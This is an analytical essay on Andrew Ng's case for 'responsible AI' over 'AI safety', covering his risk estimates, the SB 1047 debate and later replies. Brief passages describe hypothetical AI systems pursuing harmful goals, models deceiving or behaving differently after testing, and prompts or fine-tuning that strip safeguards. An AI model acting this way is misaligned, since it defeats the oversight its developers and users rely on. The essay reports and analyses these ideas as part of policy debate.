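# Andrew Ng's case for saying "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety"

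## The two terms and Ng's views on AI risk before 2025

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and teaches at Stanford University. He writes a weekly letter in *The Batch*, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. In his February 2025 letter, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, he proposed that people say “responsible AI” instead of “AI safety”, because he thinks AI is neither safe nor unsafe in itself and harm depends on how people use it.

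"AI safety" means research and policy meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people use the term for all such harms, and others use it mainly for catastrophic ones. "Responsible AI" is the practice of building and using AI so that identifiable people and organisations are accountable for its effects. Both terms were in use before Ng contrasted them.

### Where the terms came from

The researcher David Krueger, who belongs to the community that fears AI could cause human extinction, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015. He thinks the community chose the term to make its work respectable, because it also covered ordinary engineering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but researchers with little interest in extinction also took up the label, and those who did care about it began to say "AI existential safety" to set themselves apart.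 Others moved to "alignment", the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Krueger thinks "AI safety" has since drifted back towards being shorthand for the extinction worry, though it still covers more than that.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives the opposite history in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024). She says that academic researchers and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams did the founding work and always understood safety broadly, and that the British government tried to narrow the term in 2023 when it announced its AI Safety Institute. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Krueger describes who took up the phrase, while Nelson describes who was already doing work that it could cover.

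Few of the people involved were happy with the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He suspected researchers on AI bias of broadening the term "AI safety" to suppress work on extinction. On the other side of the debate, Chen (2023) warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that official talk of safety would reduce disputes about surveillance and workers' power to routine audits and reporting requirements.

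Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, objects to the word "safety" for another reason. He calls an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. No other branch of engineering would accept that standard. Soares chose it because he thinks present techniques are far from meeting even that, and because a team that could meet it with a system powerful enough to matter would probably find it easy to make the risk much lower. Listeners who take "safety" in its everyday sense may conclude instead that a harmless but useless machine would count as success, or that safety means never accepting a risk however large the benefit. Ng also worries that talk of safety crowds out benefits. But Soares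 expects AI to destroy humanity on its present course, so we can't infer how much danger a person sees from their dislike of the word.

The idea behind "responsible AI" was also familiar in the industry by 2015. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview with Ng from February of that year, quotes Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as calling all technologies "inherently neutral" and saying that people must make sure AI is "used responsibly". Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google. By late 2023 the phrase was appearing in job titles. The speakers at a session of the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023) included Ng and Peter Hallinan, "Leader, Responsible AI" at Amazon Web Services. Hassabis's remark is very close to the argument Ng would make in 2025, but Hassabis later signed a public warning about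 extinction. Believing that technology is neutral and that its makers must behave responsibly is therefore compatible with believing that it might cause human extinction.

### From Mars to the Senate

Ng did not think so. In the 2015 interview, he said he did not work on stopping AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He told Splinter that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and pointed to translation software, which had processed far more text than any person could read but still translated much worse than people. He worried more about jobs. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported a shorter version of the Mars comparison that Ng gave at a conference the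 next year: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

The comparison combines a forecast that the danger is very distant with a judgement that nobody can usefully research it yet. It also describes the danger as malice, which most of the worried researchers did not have in mind. Commenters in a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), objected that the fear was of software pursuing goals its makers did not intend, which requires no ill will.

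Ng came back to the subject in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on May 30 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes it in full. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, whom Ng said he really respected. In his June letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), Ng listed risks he accepted, including bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. He no longer argued that the danger was distant, but he could not see how AI would lead to extinction. He felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, so he asked readers whom he should speak to and promised to report back.

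Ng reported back in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch on October 25, 2023. The people he had consulted described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system inadvertently wiping out humans, as humans have wiped out other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than he could prove that Earth's radio signals will not lead hostile aliens here. He also wrote that the fear was doing damage by making some high school students apprehensive about AI, because they did not want to help end humanity.

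Days later Ng went further in an interview with *The Australian Financial Review*. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, meaning software (including AI models) that anyone can download and modify, so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." He thought they wanted legislation that would cripple open-source developers, such as a licensing requirement. Hinton replied on X, in a post that Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that Ng was calling the extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, and that his own departure from Google did not fit that claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

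Hinton's reply refutes the idea that the fear is only a commercial tactic, but not the narrower charge that some companies find the fear useful. Ng had already acknowledged in his October letter that many worried people were sincere. People's motives, on either side, are not evidence of how likely extinction is, so Ng needed an argument about the risk itself. He offered one to the US Senate that December.

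The occasion was a December 6 forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The other participants included Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that the coming general AI systems differ from earlier technology and that the policies of the past fifty years are inadequate for them. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) started from the opposite premise, that AI resembles electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, with so many uses across the economy that it is hard to say briefly what they are good for.

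Ng drew from this a distinction between models and applications that underlies most of his later thinking. A model is a trained AI system before anyone builds it into a product; he described it as "essentially a piece of math". An application is a product or use built on a model, such as software for medical diagnosis. He argued that legislators can say what they want from a medical device or a self-driving car and regulate it accordingly, but with a model they have no specific use to examine. He objected especially to rules that judge a model by the amount of computation used to train it, as a recent White House order had done. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said that either could run machinery in a bioweapons lab and that sensible law regulates the weapon. He did want stricter duties for applications that carry more risk or reach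 more people, and he wanted the government to require transparency from the largest platforms. But he argued that licensing or heavy reporting rules for AI software would let big companies "pull up the ladder" and shut out new entrants.

Ng then put a number on extinction. He broke one scenario into three steps and gave each an upper limit. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, for instance because someone has asked it to cut carbon emissions: less than 0.1 percent. Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 percent. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1 percent. Multiplied together, these give

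0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one chance in 10 million over a hundred years. At that constant rate humanity could expect to wait about a billion years for such an end.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are questionable, and Ng himself called the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a system goes wrong without its developers noticing, other systems may be more likely to miss it too, especially if they were trained in similar ways. Ng based the 0.1 percent partly on the good behaviour of AI in 2023, but the estimate covers a century. If each figure were 10 percent, the answer would be one in a thousand. The calculation makes the disagreement more precise, which is what Ng had asked of the other side, but it gives little reason to prefer his figures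 to someone else's.

Ng had tested the first step himself. In the following week's letter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), he described giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a dummy function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. Over numerous attempts with different prompts, GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. This is fair evidence about one model's default behaviour in a crude test, but weak evidence about later systems that act for long periods with little supervision.

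Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously. He wrote that the main doomsday risk deserving more study was that a person, terrorist group or state would use AI to do harm. He doubted that AI would help much with a bioweapon, because an attack takes many steps, and speeding up a step that takes 10 percent of the effort leaves at least 90 percent still to do. He acknowledged that this could change if models revealed specialised procedures that were hard to find elsewhere. He was more optimistic about hacking in his Senate statement, arguing that if AI makes security flaws easier to find, defenders gain the advantage because they can repair them. He made an exception for mismatches in strength, such as a state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank.

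### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature took up a bill that did what Ng had told the Senate not to do. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, regulated models. The version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of such models. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and adopt a written safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". That term covered:

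- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued them.

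Ng attacked an earlier draft on June 5 in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor is a technology, he wrote, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He therefore argued that regulators should govern applications, based on a principle he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "Safety is a property of applications, not a property of technologies (or models)." He also argued that no one knows how to build a model that users cannot use to cause harm, because further training removes the safeguards from open models and cleverly written prompts get around those of closed ones.

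That last point can support either side. If developers cannot make safeguards last, it is unfair to demand a guarantee from them. But the decision to release a dangerous model may then be the last chance anyone has to control it, which is a reason to regulate developers.

In another letter that summer, in the issue *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (2024), Ng criticized the bill's wording. He argued that a developer might take precautions that seemed reasonable at the time and years later face a jury that disagreed, and that small open-source teams without lawyers would suffer most. He said he would instead welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standards for marking AI-generated content, and more money for safety research, among other measures. The same issue carried a disclosure that Ng sat on Amazon's board, which readers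 may fairly weigh because he had emphasized other people's financial motives.

Wiener and his colleagues amended the bill several times. In his TIME opinion piece *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (August 29, 2024), Ng acknowledged that some changes, such as the removal of criminal perjury for developers, had made it "less bad". He also softened his earlier principle, conceding that the technology itself also affects safety when he wrote that whether a general-purpose technology is safe depends "much more" on its application than on the technology.

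The motor comparison fits the bill's final text poorly. The bill asked for reasonable care, not a guarantee, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Ng's worry about hindsight and juries still applies to that text, though Marcus answered in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that makers of cars, aircraft and medicines already face this kind of liability. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it created no licensing regime. The comparison also doesn't account for the clause on models that act with limited oversight. A motor does nothing until someone builds it into a machine, but the bill was also meant to cover models that might do damage nobody had asked for.

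Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Part of his reasoning matched Ng's. He objected that the bill ignored whether developers or their customers deployed a system in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) also said that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so. On that view, some models are dangerous and the bill picked the wrong ones, which Ng had not argued.

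That week, Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he complained that people had "co-opted" the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little basis in science, and he praised many of the bill's opponents as "champions of responsible AI". Four months later, he devoted a letter to the choice between the two terms.

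## The February 2025 letter and its argument

Ng wrote the letter in response to a speech by US Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. Vance told the audience that he would talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. The summit was part of an international series that began in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments started the series to discuss safety, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR, but safety took up less and less of the meetings.

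In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) then warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Near the end he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but are tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. Ng thinks about AI in much the same way, though his own comparison does not use a weapon.

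His letter went out the next day. He quoted Vance's line, welcomed the American interest in opportunity, and then turned to the term "AI safety". His argument has six steps:

1. Language shapes thought, so it is important to use the right words.
2. Some applications of AI are clearly harmful. Ng names deepfake pornography made without people's consent, misinformation, potentially unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive applications, and he wants to stamp them out.
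3. A general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe. Ng calls "laptop safety" an obviously flawed notion, because what people do with a laptop decides whether it causes harm.
4. Other things can be unsafe because of their construction. An unsafe airplane has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot.
5. AI belongs with the laptop, because it is a general-purpose technology with numerous applications.
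6. "AI safety" presupposes that the underlying technology can be unsafe. "Responsible AI" reminds people of their duty to avoid building harmful applications and to discourage harmful uses of good ones, so it is the better term.

Ng still judges the change of term by whether it makes people safer. He believes that the Bletchley summit slowed European AI development "without making anyone safer" by wasting time on science-fiction fears. He expects the term "responsible AI" to speed up AI's benefits and help people deal with real problems, which would "actually make people safer."

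The fourth step makes the argument more careful than the slogan that all technology is neutral, because Ng accepts that the way a thing is built can make it dangerous and offers a test for this. The argument then depends on the fifth step, where he asserts that AI resembles the laptop and gives no reason beyond AI's many uses. If he is wrong about that, his first step becomes a reason against saying "responsible AI", because the phrase would draw attention to how people use AI and away from faults in the technology.

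### The laptop and the airplane

A product with many uses can still be dangerous because of how it is made. In August 2006, for example, Dell and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled about 4.1 million laptop batteries because they could overheat and catch fire, even if the owner was careful. "Laptop safety" is therefore a real concern for the people who design and test laptops.

Ng could fairly answer that nobody blames the manufacturer when a customer uses a laptop to commit fraud, and that a burning battery has nothing to do with computing. But AI's possible faults also include wrong answers and unwanted actions, which come from the same mechanisms that make AI useful.

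Electricity, Ng's usual comparison for AI, raises a similar problem. In the email that The Batch (2025) sent to subscribers on February 12, he listed automobiles, blenders, dialysis machines, food and buildings among the things that ought to be safe. The web version of *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* also lists power plants. Few technologies have more uses than electricity, yet a badly designed power plant can kill people no matter how its customers use the current. AI might likewise be neutral in its range of uses while the large systems that supply it still need to be built safely. The web version also says, unlike the email, that people should operate safe airplanes responsibly. Ng evidently sees no conflict between asking for a safe machine and asking people to use it responsibly.

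Another difficulty is that Ng compares a whole technology with a single machine. "AI" can mean the entire field, which is hard to call safe or unsafe, just as aviation is. But it can also mean a particular model, which is more like a particular airplane. Ng's airplane test can be applied to a model by giving it to a careful, skilled user who wants nothing harmful and seeing how often something goes badly wrong. If this happens often with one model and seldom with another, in the same product and on the same tasks, the difference lies in how their developers made them. Researchers have since run similar experiments on models. Ng gives no reason in the letter to think that every model would pass.

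Ng's best defence is the distinction between models and applications that he had drawn for the Senate. An airplane is a finished product with a known purpose, while a model is a component, so it makes sense to test the product. His experience running AI Fund, a studio that starts companies, gives this some support. In *Building Faster with AI*, a June 2025 talk to startup founders, he described projects on medical diagnosis and complicated legal documents in which the model worked through a task in several rounds of research, drafting and revision. He said that this way of organising the work often determined whether a system worked. If the software around a model matters so much, a test of the model alone can overstate or understate the product's risks.

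Yet engineers do test components. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft because a faulty engine endangers any airplane that uses it. Ng could reply that regulators know what to test because an aircraft engine has one job, whereas a model may be used in a spreadsheet or a hospital. That is a good reason why no test can certify a model as safe for everything, but a weaker reason for not testing at all, because some faults, such as inventing facts or ignoring instructions, would matter in nearly every use.

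Ng's list of harmful applications includes dangerous medical diagnoses, which do not fit his statement that how someone chooses to use AI "determines whether it is harmful or beneficial." Unlike someone who makes deepfake pornography, a patient who describes their symptoms honestly and receives a dangerous diagnosis has not chosen to do harm, and perhaps neither has the doctor who passed on the software's answer. Like an airplane accident, this kind of failure can happen even when people are careful.

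The distinction between models and applications helps Ng here too, because diagnostic software was one of the applications he had named to the Senate. "Use" then includes a company's decision to build a diagnostic product on a model that isn't good enough for the job, and the company is at fault. This makes the example fit his argument, but it also makes "use" very broad. If every decision to build or release something counts as use, the claim that harm depends on use is nearly true by definition, and it no longer helps us decide whether to repair the model or the product.

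In the June talk, Ng reused the electric motor comparison from his campaign against SB 1047. A motor's maker cannot control what others build with it, he said, so safety depends on how people apply it. That lack of control is a reason not to hold motor makers liable for bombs, but a motor can still be unsafe in itself, since bad wiring can electrocute the person who switches it on. The comparison also fits some AI developers better than others. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is in roughly the motor maker's position, but one that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts.

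Ng's last step, the claim that "AI safety" presupposes a technology that can be unsafe in itself, is weaker than it looks, because phrases of this form often make no such assumption. Road safety includes sober driving as well as the design of junctions, and water safety consists largely of teaching people to swim. "AI safety" could cover careful use in the same way, and some people already use it like that. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow who attended events around the Paris summit, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that the discussions of AI safety at those events engaged seriously with present-day harms and moved beyond hypothetical ones. Ng's description better fits the part of the field that wants to test and restrict models before anyone builds products on them. SB 1047 came from that part, which may be why he understands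 the term this way.

### Builders as well as users

The letter makes developers, not only users, responsible for preventing harm from AI. Ng writes that "it is our responsibility to avoid building applications that are unsafe or harmful", and adds a duty to discourage people from misusing good products. "Our" includes the developers who read his newsletter. In the June talk he told founders to "move fast and be responsible". He said insecure code was fine for a prototype on their own laptops, but they should make it secure before shipping it to anyone else. A program that leaks its customers' data is unsafe even when they use it properly, so in practice Ng asks developers to build safe products as well as to have good intentions.

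The letter is less clear about who else "our" includes. A single harmful answer may involve one company that trained the model, another that adapted it, and a third that sold the product to a hospital. Ng assigns a duty to people who build applications but does not say what the first company owes the other two. Near the end he changes his slogan to "responsible [use of] AI", which leaves out building, although that was half of his point a few paragraphs earlier. He also does not say what should happen to a builder who fails in the duty. Responsibility can mean a sense of obligation or paying damages, so people who want voluntary codes and people who want lawsuits could both adopt his term while disagreeing about what it requires.

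### Whether the words change what people think

Ng offers no evidence for his first step, but psychologists and computer scientists have tested versions of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues report two experiments on the names people give to software that makes or supports decisions. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated the thing it described.

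People thought a system described as "artificial intelligence" was more like a human than one described by most of the other terms, more capable than a "decision support system", and harder for humans to control than a "computer program". The term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in how controllable people thought the system was and 18 percent of the variation in how capable they thought it was. But when the same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that the explicit comparison with humans masked the differences between the terms.

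In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work, either assigning a factory worker to check a piece of machinery or evaluating a call-centre employee from recordings of calls. For each task, the researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker, which could also be a human manager. Overall, people considered the decision fairer and trusted the decision-maker more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The label made no difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. The effects also depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating the employee and the worst for assigning the factory work.

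These results support Ng's general point that names can affect judgement, but they give less support to his proposal. Langer and colleagues changed the name of the system itself, and their participants knew almost nothing else about it, which is when a name can influence judgement most. Ng wants to keep the word "AI" and rename the effort to prevent harm from it. His readers, and the officials he hopes to influence, also know a good deal about AI already.

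In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ng's concern by asking who is responsible when AI does harm. Americans read seven or eight pages of realistic articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions that described the system in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and the other half read the same content in neutral wording. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for incidents such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about jobs, safety testing and losing control of AI. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles warning of catastrophe.

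Across both kinds of system, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was less decisive and left open whether the wording changes how much people blame the user or the AI. People who read the warnings of catastrophe had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the data favoured no change in how much they blamed users or developers.

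The second finding gives Ng some support, since he had long complained that talk of extinction frightens people away from AI. But these readers were responding to the content of the articles, so a speaker who said "responsible AI" and then described the end of humanity would probably frighten an audience just as much. Hou and colleagues caution that they measured opinions after a single session, and that small effects could build up over years of repetition. Ng might well have that slower process in mind.

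Surveys do show a link between language and attitudes. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked a nationally representative American sample for metaphors for AI, and collected more than 12,000 responses over a year. The metaphors, together with the impressions behind them, predicted how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it, explaining about a fifth of the variation in each. Metaphors may shape trust, but it is equally possible that people who already trust AI choose friendlier metaphors, and a survey cannot separate the two explanations.

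A name that changes people's opinions may still not change their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that explicitly warned of the flattery made people think the chatbot less objective and its answers worse, but had only a limited effect on how far people took its advice. Ng hopes that a new term will lead to better decisions, which requires changing what people do, and that is harder than changing their survey answers.

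None of these experiments compared "AI safety" with "responsible AI". Researchers could test this directly and easily enough by describing the same accident or bill under each name and asking people who should act and how. Ng's first step is plausible as a general claim, but until someone runs such a test, nobody knows how large an effect his proposed change would have.

### Bletchley, Paris and European AI

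Ng gives no evidence that the Bletchley summit slowed AI development in Europe, and it is hard to see how it could have done so directly. Governments, including China's, signed a declaration that AI carries risks and that they would develop policies to deal with them. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears human extinction from AI, describes the declaration as routine diplomacy and thinks the practical work mattered more. Leading AI companies promised to write policies for handling dangerous capabilities, governments laid the foundations for new institutions, and the process led to an international scientific report on AI safety. None of this placed a legal duty on a European startup. When Vance complained in Paris about the burden of European rules, he named the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection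 law, both of which predate the Bletchley summit.

The claim would be easier to defend if it were about attention. Ng had argued in his Senate statement that political leaders have limited time for AI, and that sensational worries can distract them from risky products already on the market. A summit on extinction might harm Europe by distracting its leaders, even if it led to no new rules. But that harm would be difficult to measure, and Ng does not try to measure it.

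His other charge, that Bletchley made nobody safer, is also hard to settle. By the time of the Paris summit, all the major Western AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. thezvi credits the summits with these frameworks. He was pleasantly surprised by Microsoft's, which requires tests throughout training, but thought Meta's showed disdain for the whole exercise. All of them are voluntary, and he doubts that companies under competitive pressure will keep to them. It seems fair to say that nobody has shown the frameworks prevented any harm, but Ng's claim that Bletchley made nobody safer is stronger than that.

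The organisers of the Paris summit replaced "Safety" with "Action" in its title, a change of name like the one Ng proposes, and the discussion changed too. The final statement dealt with jobs, market concentration and linguistic diversity, and according to thezvi it left out catastrophic risk. The United States and the United Kingdom still declined to sign it, and the British government objected that it did too little on national security. Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, attributed the shift to France's ambition to build its own AI industry, the movement for open-source models, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in matching leading models at a fraction of the cost. If Reich is right, governments had other reasons to lose interest in safety, so the summit doesn't show what a change of name does by itself.

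## Replies and developments from 2025 to mid-2026

No AI safety researcher seems to have published a full-length reply to *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, although Geoffrey Hinton had answered Ng publicly in 2023. A blogger hostile to regulation replied directly in *AI safety versus responsible AI by Andrew Ng* (2025), posted the day after the letter went out. The blogger called the proposal "futile semantics or virtue signalling" and praised Vance for putting opportunity ahead of safety. The blogger also thought Ng contradicted himself by listing unsafe medical diagnoses among AI's harmful applications.

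The stronger arguments on both sides come from people who were not answering Ng, and some of them wrote before he did.

### Why a model cannot recognise phishing

Ng had borrowed his principle that safety is a property of applications from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued for it in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, the use of emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software.

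A criminal and a manager might both ask a model for the same email, telling an employee that a project is due soon and that the details are attached. In the criminal's case, the harm is in the attachment or a linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to. To be sure that a model would never help with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger is real, since in their own small tests models used public information to write persuasive messages tailored to particular people. But they think the best defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whoever wrote the message.

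They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist can ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries, then add misleading context. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model doesn't have and that training can't supply. This gives Ng a reason, missing from his letter, why AI should resemble a laptop.

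The argument is narrower than Ng's conclusion, though. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their essay was "primarily about misuse" and that the reasoning applied less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They made an exception for people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they said studying models makes sense. They cited an investigation in which most models often answered questions about elections wrongly. So for medical diagnoses, the blogger's example, Ng's closest allies would examine the model as well as the product.

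Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated deepfake pornography, the first harm on Ng's list, as an exception to their rule, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, because that inconveniences legitimate users far less than a refusal to write emails would. So the model can be a sensible place to prevent a harm even when the harm depends entirely on context. Cullen (2024) argued more generally in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to their essay, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

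Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than Ng on who should bear the cost of harmful uses. They think that developers morally ought to bear some of it, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but that the law has no tool to make them do so. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

### Loss of control needs a separate argument

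*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, addresses loss of control separately from criminal misuse such as phishing, because loss of control need not involve anyone who means harm. The term refers to an AI system acting against the intentions of the people running it.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They expect organisations to give AI systems power only after the systems have worked reliably where less is at stake, and to keep monitoring them and limiting what they can access. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero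 and that research could find out. They compare this to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

This is a reasonable argument for thinking catastrophe unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The robot in the story is badly made, and the remedy is to redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some ways of building AI are more likely to produce misalignment, such as training a system to maximise a single score over a long period, though they expect the results to be more ineffective than dangerous. Their optimism depends on tests catching bad systems early, so systems that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would undermine it. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can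 work on.

### Whether "AI safety" assumes that AI is dangerous

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts a project as part of AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This definition covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes, whether the harm comes from the machine or from the person using it. It would therefore count someone as an AI safety researcher if they agreed entirely with Ng's letter and studied how to eliminate deepfake pornography.

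Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the field starts from the premise that AI systems are "potentially dangerous in myriad ways". Their definition requires only that these systems can cause harm, which Ng accepts about applications, and doesn't contain the presupposition he objected to.

They admit that many researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, for work on disasters that future systems might cause, and they think this is a mistake. They agree with Ng about the problem, but they would broaden the term rather than drop it as he would. One of their reasons is technical. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, so it makes little sense for separate groups to study the two. They would like AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

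They also explain more concretely than Ng why the words matter. A field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult, whether or not they change how people think. Their main practical argument is weaker. They compare a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm the work would prevent with one that concentrates on future catastrophes, and conclude that the first would prevent more harm. That is probably true, but they assume that the first community chooses well, and giving the field a broader name doesn't make researchers do that.

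Their definition of AI safety leaves out much of what Ng's term emphasises. They treat accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people AI has harmed, rather than of preventing harm, so much of it falls outside AI safety. If they are right, "responsible AI" can't simply replace "AI safety". A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, needs both someone to reduce wrong answers and a way to decide who compensates a patient who gets one.

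The broad meaning of "AI safety" that philosophers have proposed is also used in a computer science course at Stanford, where Ng teaches. In the lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos's examples of AI safety problems include a deepfake fraud, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, mass job losses and a future AI that pursues its own goals. Stamos lists who causes the harm in each case, and for the fraud it is "a human using AI as a tool". The course deals mostly with problems of that kind.

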